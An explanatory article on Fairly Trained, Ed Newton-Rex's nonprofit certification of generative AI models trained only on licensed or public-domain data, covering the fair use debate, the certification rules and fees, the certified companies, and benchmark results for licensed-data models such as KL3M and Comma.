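# Fairly Trained and the Certification of AI Models Trained with Consent

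## Why did Ed Newton-Rex leave Stability AI and found Fairly Trained?

In November 2023, Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, over its position that US law lets developers train generative AI models on copyrighted work without permission. These models learn to produce text, images, audio or video from many existing examples, called training data. Newton-Rex, a composer who had spent more than a decade building AI music software, launched Fairly Trained in January 2024. The nonprofit certifies generative AI models whose developers used no copyrighted work without permission.

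### How training raises a copyright question

A modern generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. Developers run training examples through the network, measure how far its output is from the expected output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the weights capture patterns that also apply to requests that weren't part of training.

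Training an AI model requires copying works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats, make filtered subsets and load them in batches during training. Copyright gives the rights holder, often a label, publisher or stock library rather than the work's creator, the exclusive right to reproduce a work. These copies can therefore infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence (the rights holder's permission on stated terms) or a legal defence.

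People disagree about whether the finished model also contains copies. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 gigabytes while its training images take up some 80,000, and that no compression could fit all the images into the weights. The Office pointed to a model that, given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a portrait nearly identical to one in its training data. Both can be true, since a model may retain a few works almost whole and only patterns from the rest.

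The main US defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The developer has to prove it, and a court weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original.
2. The nature of the copied work.
3. How much of the work the user took.
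4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

On the first factor, the Office thinks that training on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. But it considers an audio model that learns from recordings to make new ones, the kind of product Newton-Rex worked on, "at best, modestly transformative", because the new recordings serve the same listeners as the originals.

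The Supreme Court has twice called the fourth factor the most important, and the Office divides the harm it covers into three kinds. Lost sales occur when people take a copy in place of the original, for instance because a model reproduces it on request. Lost licensing is the loss of fees a rights holder would otherwise have collected. The computer scientist Katherine Lee and colleagues warned the Office that the reasoning here is circular, because a market for training licences counts against fair use, but no such market can develop if training is fair use. Market dilution occurs when outputs that copy no particular work still crowd the market. In the Office's example, if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the human-written ones that the model learned from will probably sell fewer copies.

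Newton-Rex's legal argument depends mostly on dilution, the least settled of the three. The Office accepted the theory but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) called the theory new and untested, and thought the whole report might be dead on arrival. The Office released the report only as a "pre-publication" version. HHR Art Law (2025) noted in July that the Office had not issued a final version since the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress.

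### From Jukedeck to Stability AI

Newton-Rex began building a composing program in 2010 and founded a London company, Jukedeck, around it in 2012. Users chose a genre, instruments and a duration, and the website returned a royalty-free track in about 20 seconds. The first version needed little training data because its programmers entered the probabilities of notes and chords by hand. By 2017 Jukedeck had switched to neural networks for composing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought Jukedeck in 2019. Newton-Rex led ByteDance's AI music lab and then, according to his profile at King's College London, product for TikTok in Europe. He later became chief product officer of the music app Voisey, which Snap bought in late 2020, and joined Stability AI in 2022.

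Newton-Rex was a composer throughout, with choral music in the catalogues of Boosey & Hawkes and Novello. In 2022 he set text from a language model to music for choir and piano. He later told Scientific American that he probably would not do it again (*This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*).

Newton-Rex was vice president of audio at Stability AI, where his team built Stable Audio, a music generator. They trained it on a production music library called AudioSparx, and Sifted reported that Stability AI shared revenue with the library in exchange for the data. By the time he objected to unlicensed training, he had already released a product that didn't use it, while the company trained other models on unlicensed work.

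### The submission and the resignation

In August 2023 the Copyright Office asked the public how copyright law should treat AI, and it received more than 10,000 comments. Stability AI filed a 23-page response in October. On the opening page, the company described AI development as "an acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" that fair use protects. Later in the filing, it called it "doubtful" that generative AI would be possible without that defence. Complete Music Update (2023) found that OpenAI made the same argument in its own submission.

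Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, explained the reasoning more fully to the US Senate. In July 2023 he told a subcommittee, in testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), that AI is "a tool, not a substitute for creators". His later *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* repeated the submission's sentence on fair use and described how models are trained. He wrote that models learn "unprotectable ideas, facts, and structures" and do not stitch existing works together, that they rely on no single work, and that training leaves people as free as before to use and enjoy the originals.

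Newton-Rex resigned in mid-November. Complete Music Update reported it on 16 November in *Stability AI's VP Of Audio resigns* (2023), and Music Business Worldwide published his letter, *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*. He thanked the founder, Emad Mostaque, for the chance to build Stable Audio, and wrote that Stability AI took a more nuanced view than some of its competitors. But he had failed to change the company's prevailing opinion on fair use. He quoted the fourth fair use factor and argued that models that can produce competing works cannot satisfy it. He added that nobody designed fair use with generative AI in mind and that, whatever the law, it was wrong in itself for companies worth billions to use creators' work without permission to make things that might replace those creators.

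Newton-Rex also told the BBC, in *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*, that his criticism applied to every AI company that held this view, which he said was most of them. Mostaque replied publicly that fair use "supports creative development". On 6 December, Newton-Rex submitted the main part of his letter to the Copyright Office as his own comment, and the Office cited it in its 2025 report. Stability AI told Scientific American in early 2024 that its position had not changed.

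### Competition with the originals

Newton-Rex has since supported the market argument with evidence. In a 2025 speech in Washington, which Publishers Weekly reported, he mentioned filmmakers who planned to use AI music in all their future projects, and the artist Kelly McKernan, whose income reportedly fell by a third after the image generator Midjourney trained on their work. The same article cites a study by the freelance platform Upwork, which found that postings for writing jobs fell 8% after the release of ChatGPT and those for graphic design fell 18% after image generators appeared.

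These figures suggest that generative AI takes work from people, but they are little evidence against unlicensed training in particular, because a fully licensed model would compete for the same jobs. Stable Audio competes with people who write production music, including those whose tracks were never in the AudioSparx library and who get no share of the revenue. With a licence, the people behind the training data have agreed to its use, usually for payment. The competition argument is therefore a better reason to seek consent than to expect consent to protect livelihoods.

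Defenders of fair use mostly concede that AI models compete with the works they are trained on, but deny that this competition weighs against fair use. Meta told the US Copyright Office that the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm, does not count against a use merely because it lets the copier sell works of the same type. It relied on *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which a games company copied a rival's code to learn how to make its own games run on the rival's console. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit, said it could think of no fair use case that defined market harm broadly enough to include such competition. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman argued that copying whole works is reasonable when it is a technical step in a process that never delivers the original expression to a new audience. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known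 open licences, said in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* that AI training is generally fair use.

Style is a difficult issue for Newton-Rex's side because anyone may write and sell a song in another songwriter's style. Chamber of Progress, in *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO*, urged legislators to keep this legal, and the Copyright Office agrees that copyright does not protect style as a separate element. The main question is whether a court may treat lawful competition as harm when unlicensed copying made that competition possible. The Office thinks it may, since the statute covers any "effect" on the potential market. It also distinguishes the *Sega* line of cases, where copying was the only way to reach functional code that copyright does not protect. Training on songs to produce songs does not overcome any such obstacle. That distinction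 seems fair, though it bears more on whether the use is transformative than on how far market harm extends.

### Paying for engineers and chips, but not for data

The second argument is about fairness in the ordinary sense. An AI company needs engineers, computing power and training data. In the Washington speech, Newton-Rex said companies spend up to $1 million per engineer and up to $1 billion on computing power per model, and complained that many expect to get training data for free.

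However, an engineer's time and a chip's capacity are scarce, so a company that uses them takes them from someone else, whereas the owner of a copied song can still sell it. This is roughly Brooks's point about use and enjoyment. The comparison therefore works only if creators are already entitled to charge for training, which is the matter in dispute. The venture capital firm a16z also raised a practical objection, warning that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected a licensing rule to favour companies that already own large archives. Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman added that direct licensing is feasible only for some kinds of work, depending on how many owners hold the rights.

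Some of the market for licensed training data already exists. OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's text archive in July 2023, and Shutterstock, a stock image company, made $104 million from AI licensing that year. Licensing is easier for music and stock images because a few large owners can each license a great deal at once. The open web has no such owners, and Newton-Rex told Scientific American in early 2024 that he knew of no large language model that could meet his standard.

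### Whether a model learns as a person does

Brooks compared a model in training to a student who visits a library to learn to read. On the day Fairly Trained launched, VentureBeat put this analogy to Newton-Rex. He replied that a single AI, unlike any human, can produce enough to replace demand for much of what it learned from. He also said that human learning is part of an old social contract. Everyone who published a book or a song knew that other people would learn from it, so that was "priced in", but nobody expected to be training a machine competitor.

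The Copyright Office also rejects the analogy, because fair use would not let a student copy every book in the library to get an education; the student would have to buy or borrow them. The point about scale is strong, but it is a version of the dilution theory and depends on the same unsettled law. The social contract argument is harder to turn into a legal rule, because fair use has often covered uses that authors did not foresee. In 2015, for example, a federal appeals court approved Google's scanning of whole books to build a search tool. The argument holds up better as a moral claim about what creators agreed to, and Newton-Rex's letter had already separated the moral question from the legal one.

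### The launch of Fairly Trained

Newton-Rex left Stability AI without a plan. He told Scientific American that journalists kept asking him which companies did license their data, and that a certificate seemed the quickest way to answer them. Fairly Trained launched with nine companies already certified. Its stated purpose was to show consumers and businesses which developers get consent for their training data, since this was hard for outsiders to tell. The only certificate it offered covered models that use no copyrighted work without a licence, and it excluded any developer relying on fair use.

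Fairly Trained started with four advisers: Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the company that made Siri; Elizabeth Moody, a lawyer who chairs the new media practice at Granderson Des Rochers; Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers; and the composer Max Richter. Gruber also co-founded LifeScore, one of the nine certified companies. Five organisations declared their support: Pallante's association, the Association of Independent Music Publishers, the music company Concord, the sound library Pro Sound Effects, and Universal Music Group.

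VentureBeat named Newton-Rex as chief executive and co-founder, while his King's College London profile calls him the founder. The organisation's legal form is less clear. Publishers Weekly describes it as a UK-based nonprofit, and Fairly Trained calls itself a "non-profit" without saying whether it is a charity or some type of company.

Fairly Trained's backers have money at stake. Record industry bodies told the Copyright Office that licensing is central to their members' business and that generative AI could be a new market for it. The publishers' association had filed *Reply Comments* (2023) in "forceful opposition" to the technology companies' claims, and Concord and Universal were suing the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics. Newton-Rex told VentureBeat that he had no part in any lawsuit and that Fairly Trained had no funding apart from its fees. Still, support from these organisations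 is better evidence that large rights holders want to sell licences than that individual writers and musicians want to grant them. In August 2024 the trade magazine The Bookseller reported that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from AI licensing deals, and that its authors could not opt out.

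## What does the Licensed Model certification require, and how is it checked?

Fairly Trained's only certificate is the Licensed Model certification, or L certification. Any organisation that offers a generative AI model can apply, whatever the model produces. The applicant must account for all of its training data, check who holds the rights to that data, and keep records of what it used.

### Four permitted sources of data

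Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every item of training data must fall into one of four categories:

1. Data that someone explicitly gave the developer for training, under a contract with a party that has the rights to make such an agreement.
2. Data under an open licence "appropriate to the use-case".
3. Works in the public domain globally.
4. Data that the developer fully owns.

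The first category requires a contract that explicitly covers training, so a licence to stream a music catalogue isn't enough.

An open licence gives the public standing permission to reuse a work, sometimes with conditions such as attribution. A licence that forbids commercial use is presumably not appropriate for a company that sells access to its model. Open licences are also the weakest of the four forms of consent, because many people chose them before generative AI existed. Newton-Rex's point that authors never expected to train a machine competitor applies to these people too.

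The public domain category is stricter than it looks, because copyright lasts for different periods in different countries. A novel that a British author published in 1925 has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021. But if the author died in 1960, the novel stays in copyright in Britain until the end of 2030, so a developer would have to leave it out or license it.

Ownership is the simplest category, though a company can own works that its employees or contractors made without ever asking them about training.

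These categories exclude works that a developer copied from the web in the belief that it needed no licence. Fairly Trained rules out reliance on fair use or any "similar" exception. That presumably includes the text and data mining exceptions in some countries' copyright law, which allow people to copy works for computer analysis without a licence. The blogger Tim Boucher objected to a headline in The Verge that described certified models as ones that "don't violate copyright", pointing out that fair use isn't infringement. He is right, so a developer can fail Fairly Trained's test without breaking any law.

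### Third-party models and synthetic data

Developers often build on models that other people trained. Fairly Trained applies the same requirements to any third-party or open model that an applicant uses, and to any model that generates synthetic training data for the applicant.

Without the rule on synthetic data, the certificate would be easy to get around. A developer could train one model on scraped photographs, use it to generate new pictures, and train a second model on those. The second model's training data would contain none of the scraped photographs, but much of what it learned would come from them. Newton-Rex calls this "copyright laundering" in *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable*.

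The rule is hard to meet because applicants have to know the history of models they didn't build. TIME correspondent Billy Perrigo (2024) noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic reveal little about the datasets behind their largest models. A small company that wanted to caption its training images with one of those models could not show that the captions are acceptable.

### Due diligence and record keeping

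The second requirement is a "robust process" for due diligence, including thorough checks on whether the data provider holds the rights. A licence is invalid if the provider had no right to grant it, as when someone uploads another person's recording to a stock library. Music needs particular care because a track usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, often with different owners.

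The third requirement is a similarly robust process for recording which data the developer used in each training run. If a licence later turns out to be invalid, the developer can identify which models it trained on the affected works.

Fairly Trained doesn't define "robust" or "thorough" in its published requirements, or set a minimum number of checks, so its reviewers have a good deal of discretion.

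### Application, fees and withdrawal

An applicant first fills in a short online form. Fairly Trained then contacts the company and guides it through a longer written submission. Newton-Rex told Scientific American that the questions mainly cover what the training data is and what internal processes ensure employees use only that data. The company pays a submission fee when it sends in its answers. Fairly Trained reviews them, asks for more information if needed, and grants the certificate once the successful applicant pays an annual fee. It re-evaluates each certificate every year.

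Both fees depend on the applicant's annual revenue:

| Annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 | $650 |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| $500,000 to $5 million | $250 | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| $5 million to $10 million | $350 | $4,000 | $4,350 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

A company with revenue of $3 million, for example, pays $250 to apply and, if certified, $2,000 a year. The $250 is a one-time charge, according to VentureBeat.

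Newton-Rex told VentureBeat that the fees were meant to cover costs and were low enough not to put off AI companies. He said the first nine certifications took place over about a month, but did not say which of those companies had paid or how much.

The fee structure gives Fairly Trained a financial incentive to certify applicants. It earns nine times as much in the first year from accepting the $3 million company as from rejecting it, and at launch it had no other income. Any certifier that charges its applicants has this conflict of interest, and it isn't evidence that Fairly Trained has made a bad decision. The fees also limit how much checking it can afford. Even a company with billions in revenue pays only $6,500 in its first year, which would cover little of the work of tracing who owns several hundred thousand recordings.

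Fairly Trained expects certified companies to report any change in their training data that would disqualify them, and it then rescinds the certificate. It also reserves the right to withdraw a certificate, without a refund, if new information about a company's practices would have changed the original decision.

### Products built from several models

From the start, a company could certify either its whole organisation or a single model. But many AI products combine several models trained on different data, and a certificate for one of them could mislead people about the rest. In August 2024, Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* introduced a separate badge for individual models. Companies that receive the badge must tell users which parts of their system are certified and which are not. The music companies Jen and Kits AI were the first to receive it.

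Fairly Trained's own example was an image generator made of a U-Net, a text encoder and an autoencoder. In a typical design, the U-Net is the main network, which starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture emerges. To save computing power, it works on a compressed version of the picture, which the autoencoder expands to full size at the end. The text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer the U-Net.

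Suppose a company trained its U-Net and autoencoder on photographs and captions licensed from a stock library, but downloaded a free text encoder that had been trained on text scraped from the web. The product as a whole would fail certification, because third-party models have to meet the same requirements. The company could still apply for the individual badge for the U-Net and the autoencoder. If it succeeded, it would have to tell users that those two models are certified and that the text encoder, which interprets their prompts, is not.

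If the photographs had come without captions and the company had used another AI model to write the captions, those captions would be synthetic data. If that model had been trained on scraped images, the U-Net would also fail, even if the company had licensed every photograph.

When it announced the badge, Fairly Trained didn't address the U-Net's dependence on the text encoder. During training, the U-Net learns to respond to the numbers that the text encoder produces, so some of its ability depends on the scraped text. On a strict reading of the rule about third-party models, the U-Net should therefore fail. But then the badge would be of little use to the products it is meant for, so Fairly Trained presumably looks only at the data that each model learned from directly. It also didn't prescribe any wording or place for the notice to users, though a sentence beside the prompt box would tell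 them much more than a line deep in a help page.

### A review without the datasets

Fairly Trained doesn't ask applicants to hand over their datasets for an audit. Perrigo reported this at the launch, along with an objection from Abeba Birhane, a scholar who studies the contents of large AI datasets. She said someone has to see the datasets to verify whether they contain problematic material. Without them, she said, it is "really difficult to say" whether the review is enough.

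Newton-Rex agreed that there was "an element of trust" and that people could discuss whether more was necessary. He thought a trust-based system would work at least at the start, because companies that give false information risk losing the certificate later, and because most companies that rely on fair use are open about it and so have little reason to pretend otherwise. He similarly told Scientific American that Fairly Trained doesn't "dive into your systems" but that its method was adequate "for now" to distinguish companies that rely on fair use from those that don't.

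He seems to have given Dom Aversano a different answer in *A Q&A with AI regulator Ed Newton-Rex*. Asked how Fairly Trained gets accurate knowledge of the data each company uses, he replied by email, "They share their data with us confidentially." He may have meant written descriptions of the data, which would fit what he told the other two publications, but if he meant the datasets themselves, the accounts conflict.

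His point about openness holds for developers that publicly defend scraping, since they are unlikely to apply for a certificate that excludes it. But the certificate is worth having only if customers prefer certified products, and that preference gives companies a reason to hide scraped data. The threat of losing the certificate deters them only if someone is likely to find out. A lawsuit, a former employee, or a model that reproduces a song its developer never licensed could expose the data, but none of these is part of the yearly re-evaluation.

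Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than lies. A developer may believe that its library is properly licensed when some of the contributors had no right to upload their files. Birhane's remedy would only partly solve this. An inspector with access to the files could spot a famous song or a watermark, but would also need the contracts to establish who owns an obscure recording. A sample audit, in which the certifier picks a few hundred items and asks for the paperwork on each, would be cheaper than a full inspection and catch more than a questionnaire.

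### Consent from labels and stock libraries

Fairly Trained counts a licence as consent even when it comes from an organisation that itself licenses work from creators, such as a record label or a stock image library, so the creators may not have been involved in the decision.

Stability AI's deal with the music library AudioSparx is a useful test of the certification's requirements. AudioSparx supplied the training music for Stable Audio, the product Newton-Rex's team built. According to Stable Audio, its first two models trained only on music from AudioSparx, and all of the library's artists could opt out. The Decoder reported that the library had more than 800,000 files, including sound effects and single-instrument tracks. According to Newton-Rex, only 10% of members opted out.

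It isn't clear what the other 90% wanted. Some may have stayed in because they hoped for a share of the revenue. Newton-Rex cites the figure as an example of how few people use opt-outs, mostly, he thinks, because they don't know that they can or how to. If he is right, the fact that 90% didn't opt out is poor evidence that they agreed. Yet a deal like this appears to meet his organisation's first requirement, provided that AudioSparx's contracts with its members allowed it to license their music for training.

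Certification does not require an opt-out. The published requirements do not distinguish AudioSparx from the academic publisher Wiley, whose authors could not opt out of its AI deals. Fairly Trained checks for the consent of the rights holder or its agent, so its home page is somewhat misleading when it refers to data "provided with the consent of its creators".

Fairly Trained answers that creators disagree about whether an aggregator may license their work and whether an opt-out is enough. It says the L certification is meant only to distinguish companies that license their data from those that scrape it and claim fair use, not to settle that debate. That is a reasonable place to start, and requiring individual consent might have left almost nobody to certify. But it doesn't address the cases creators are most likely to dispute. VentureBeat asked Newton-Rex about Adobe and Shutterstock,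 which say their contributors' terms of service already allow them to train models. He declined to comment on models Fairly Trained hadn't certified, and said he hoped the companies would apply if they thought they qualified.

### Payment, credit and outputs

The certificate doesn't require a developer to pay anyone or to credit the works it used. Fairly Trained reasons that payment and credit follow from consent, because rights holders want different things and each can set a price or insist on credit before giving permission.

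This works for whoever negotiates the licence. A label can ask for payment and get it, but how much reaches the musicians depends on their contracts with the label, which Fairly Trained doesn't examine. Boucher supports fully licensed datasets but wants clear mechanisms for paying artists directly. Open licences usually involve no negotiation, because the permission is already public.

The requirements also cover only a model's training data. A certified music generator could reproduce a licensed song almost note for note, or imitate a living singer when prompted, without breaching the published rules. A licence can limit such uses, but Fairly Trained leaves that to the parties.

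### Later certificates and other labels

At the launch, Fairly Trained said that future certifications would deal with "more nuanced questions" such as opt-in versus opt-out. None has appeared. In October 2026 its home page still described the L certification as "our first" and said it planned to add more. Its list of certified companies had only one heading, for the L certification, in December 2025. The latest of the three posts on its blog, from August 2024, announced the individual badge, which is a version of the same certificate.

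Other organisations have developed related labels. AI:OK, a project based at Dublin City University, launched in June 2024 to identify ethically aligned music products and services. The Insight Centre, the university research centre that hosts the project, lists a "Trustmark" certification system among its main offerings. AI:OK develops tools and standards for ethical AI in music and the creative industries, so its scope is broader than consent for training data. It is more an ally of Fairly Trained than a competitor, since AI:OK (2024) named Fairly Trained among its supporters at launch.

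A Japanese scheme checks whether individual performers have consented, a question Fairly Trained leaves to labels and libraries. In September 2025, the AI voice software company ElevenLabs (2025) announced a partnership with AILAS, a Japanese nonprofit, to give professional voices authenticated IDs. Users can check an ID to confirm that a voice was registered with consent and is authorised for AI use. Each ID covers only one voice, however, and that voice could still run on a model trained on other people's unlicensed recordings.

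## Which companies have been certified, and what do they show about training on licensed data?

Between January and August 2024, Fairly Trained announced certificates for 16 companies. Twelve of them work in music, and none is a leading AI laboratory.

| Product | January 2024 | March 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Beatoven.ai, Boomy, Endel, LifeScore, Rightsify, Somms.ai, Soundful, Tuney | Frostbite Orckings, Infinite Album, Lemonaide | Jen |
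| Voice | – | Voicemod | Kits AI |
| Images | BRIA AI | – | – |
| Text | – | KL3M | – |

On 13 December 2025, Fairly Trained's list had 13 names, all from the first two groups. BRIA AI, Jen and Kits AI were missing, although Fairly Trained described the list as the companies and models "that we've certified so far". It gave no reason for leaving them out, so their absence is not evidence that they broke the rules. The list had gained no names since March 2024.

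BRIA AI was the only image-generation company to receive a certificate. According to Scientific American, the Israeli firm had recently raised $24 million and said it trained its models only on pictures licensed from sources such as Getty Images. Its chief executive, Yair Adato, welcomed the certificate as a response to the industry's "opacity in data procurement".

### What the certified companies make

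Fairly Trained publishes only a line or two about each company. Of the 13 entries, only the one for Frostbite Orckings gives the source of the training data, so customers who want to know whose work was used to train the other products have to ask the companies.

Frostbite Orckings is a virtual metal band from the company Musical Bits. Its model generates melodic death metal, and all of its training material is based on input that the team members created themselves. Consent is about as clear as it can be because the people who created the input also built the model, but using only their own material limits the model to one band's style.

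Several other companies make background music. Beatoven.ai, Soundful and Tuney sell tracks to video makers and brands, while Endel generates soundscapes to help people concentrate, relax or sleep. Infinite Album produces music for games as they are played, and LifeScore turns existing recordings into remixes that keep changing. Amateurs have made more than 18 million songs with Boomy. Somms.ai trains custom models for record labels, publishers and artists, many of whom presumably already control the recordings they want to use.

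Voicemod, which changes a user's voice in real time, was the first certified company with speech models. Fairly Trained also certified Kits AI's voice and instrument models, including those in a library of singers who are paid each time someone downloads their voice. Jen's certificate covers the audio models behind its music generator.

These companies show that a business can build specialised audio products without scraping. But most of the products are narrow. A generator of sleep sounds doesn't have to answer history questions or write computer code, so its developer needs far less data than the developer of a general chatbot.

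### Why no leading AI laboratory is on the list

Newton-Rex told Scientific American that he started with small companies because they have less red tape and move faster. That explains the first nine certificates, but by December 2025 large companies had been able to apply for almost two years.

Newton-Rex has said that many of the big developers would fail certification, and OpenAI has confirmed that it trains its language models partly on publicly available material from the internet. A company can certify a single model, but *9 ethical genAI music tools* (2024), a survey of the certified music companies in the 6 'P's in AI Pods newsletter, noted that none of the big developers had a certificate even for their music products. Stability AI didn't appear on the December 2025 list either, although it licensed the music for Stable Audio.

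The fees are too low to be much of an obstacle, so a large developer that qualifies but doesn't apply probably sees little to gain. Certification might even hurt it, because a badge on its music generator would draw attention to its uncertified language model.

Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, doubted from the start that customers would care. He wrote that ethical labels usually come with higher prices, and that they work only if enough buyers can pay, want to do the right thing and understand what the label means. He was most doubtful that buyers would understand the label, because copyright is complicated. But he thought KL3M, a language model for lawyers, might succeed where other certified products struggled, because its customers were "terrified" of doing something illegal.

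### KL3M and the claim that it couldn't be done

On 5 December 2023, about six weeks before Fairly Trained launched, OpenAI sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, photographs, scraps of code and government documents. It added that a model limited to public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be "an interesting experiment" but wouldn't meet people's needs.

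OpenAI's sentence is about copyrighted material, which includes licensed material, so a model trained entirely on licensed books would be consistent with it. But many people took it to mean that developers can't manage with only the works they have permission to use, and Newton-Rex thought at the time that no one had "even come close" to meeting his standard with a language model.

KL3M, short for Kelvin Legal Large Language Model, was certified in March 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* said the certification did "considerable damage" to the AI companies' argument. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* concluded more broadly that generative AI models can be trained more fairly "in any creative field".

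The model came from 273 Ventures, a startup founded by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz and the legal technology entrepreneur Michael Bommarito. According to VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024), they trained it on about 350 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mainly from US government documents and old legal filings. The first two versions had 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The smaller version could run on a MacBook Air, and 273 Ventures trained the larger on a single machine with eight graphics chips. A version with 3.7 billion parameters followed.

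OpenAI had listed government documents among the things that copyright covers, and in Britain it does cover them. But US law gives no copyright to works of the federal government, and KL3M's developers used this exemption. The exemption applies only under US law, so it isn't clear that the documents meet Fairly Trained's requirement that works be in the public domain globally. Fairly Trained didn't address this when it announced the certificate.

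*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) later described how the developers choose data. They accept a document if it was free of copyright when created, has since entered the public domain, or has a permissive enough licence. By then the collection had grown to 132 million documents from 16 sources. About 72% of its estimated tokens come from company filings to the US financial regulator, which remain under copyright. The developers include them because securities law and the regulator's terms give the public enough rights to use them. But the companies had to file these documents and never specifically agreed to AI training.

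KL3M is therefore good evidence that a developer can build a language model without scraping the web, but it barely tests whether developers can license what they need, because public domain documents require neither consent nor payment. The head of the Authors Guild welcomed the March certificates as a step towards consent and compensation for authors, although KL3M's developers had avoided the need for either.

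### How well KL3M performs

Most published measurements of KL3M are of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. To calculate perplexity, a tester records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

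ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* lists scores of 2.00 on legal text, 9.61 on news articles and 18.25 on Wikipedia-style text for the model, which the nonprofit now maintains. 273 Ventures reported that the model beat 10 others, including GPT-2 Large, on legal and wiki text and produced less toxic output than Microsoft's Phi-2.

These results are less impressive than they look. Legal documents repeat standard phrases, which makes them easy to predict, and KL3M had trained on a lot of legal text. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and KL3M uses its own tokenizer. The figures may also contain a mistake, since ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model* gives exactly the same three scores for a model more than twice the size with a different architecture.

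KL3M's developers were modest about its abilities. When 273 Ventures released the dataset behind it in 2023, Katz said in Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models* that Kelvin "can't write you a sonnet like GPT-4". He later told VentureBeat that the finished model worked further beyond law than he had expected, because the law touches almost every topic. The ALEA Institute recommends the 1.7-billion-parameter version mainly as a base for further training, since it is small and its developers didn't train it to follow instructions. Given the heading "Governing Law", for example, it continues with a standard contract clause. That is useful to a law firm, but OpenAI was talking about today's leading models, which have never included KL3M.

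### Comma and the limits of permitted text

A better test of capability came in June 2025 with *The Common Pile v0.1*. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and used it to train two language models with 7 billion parameters each. Both are called Comma. One trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

The researchers accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which excluded licences that forbid commercial use. They also left out text written by language models. After they removed duplicates, scanning errors and other poor text, less than a quarter of the collection remained. Patents made up more than a third of what was left, but models trained on them were weaker than models trained on scientific papers. The researchers therefore used only a quarter of the patents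 and repeated the better sources six times. Scientific papers from one collection supplied 27% of the final mixture, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites supplied 13%.

The team compared the models with others of similar size on 11 tests, three of which are shown in the table. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In HumanEval, it writes short programs and succeeds if any of ten attempts works.

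| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

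Trained on the same number of tokens, Comma slightly outperformed Meta's 2023 Llama models. It did well on exam questions and code but badly on everyday scenes. Kandpal and colleagues suspect it did badly there because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of data quality, the researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Comma data produced an average score of 40.8, against 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. KL3M's data came last with 36.2, although the model trained on it here was not the one that Fairly Trained certified. At this scale, using only permitted text therefore lowered the score by a fairly small amount.

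Later comparisons had similar results. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that Comma's data beat another openly licensed collection but not the best filtered web data. The overall score of a newer dataset, MixtureVitae, came close to that of one of the web collections, but almost all of its improvement came from two tests that reward text resembling instructions. On the other nine tests, the web data scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae scored 0.59. The researchers concluded that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance, because filtering and the choice of sources matter too.

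MixtureVitae might not pass Fairly Trained's review. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes adding "risk-mitigated" text and synthetic data from permissively licensed models. A permissive licence lets people use a model, but it doesn't mean that the model's developer had permission to use its training data. *Anchored Decoding* (February 2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. It is weaker than the two larger Comma models, but its developers weren't trying to build the best small model.

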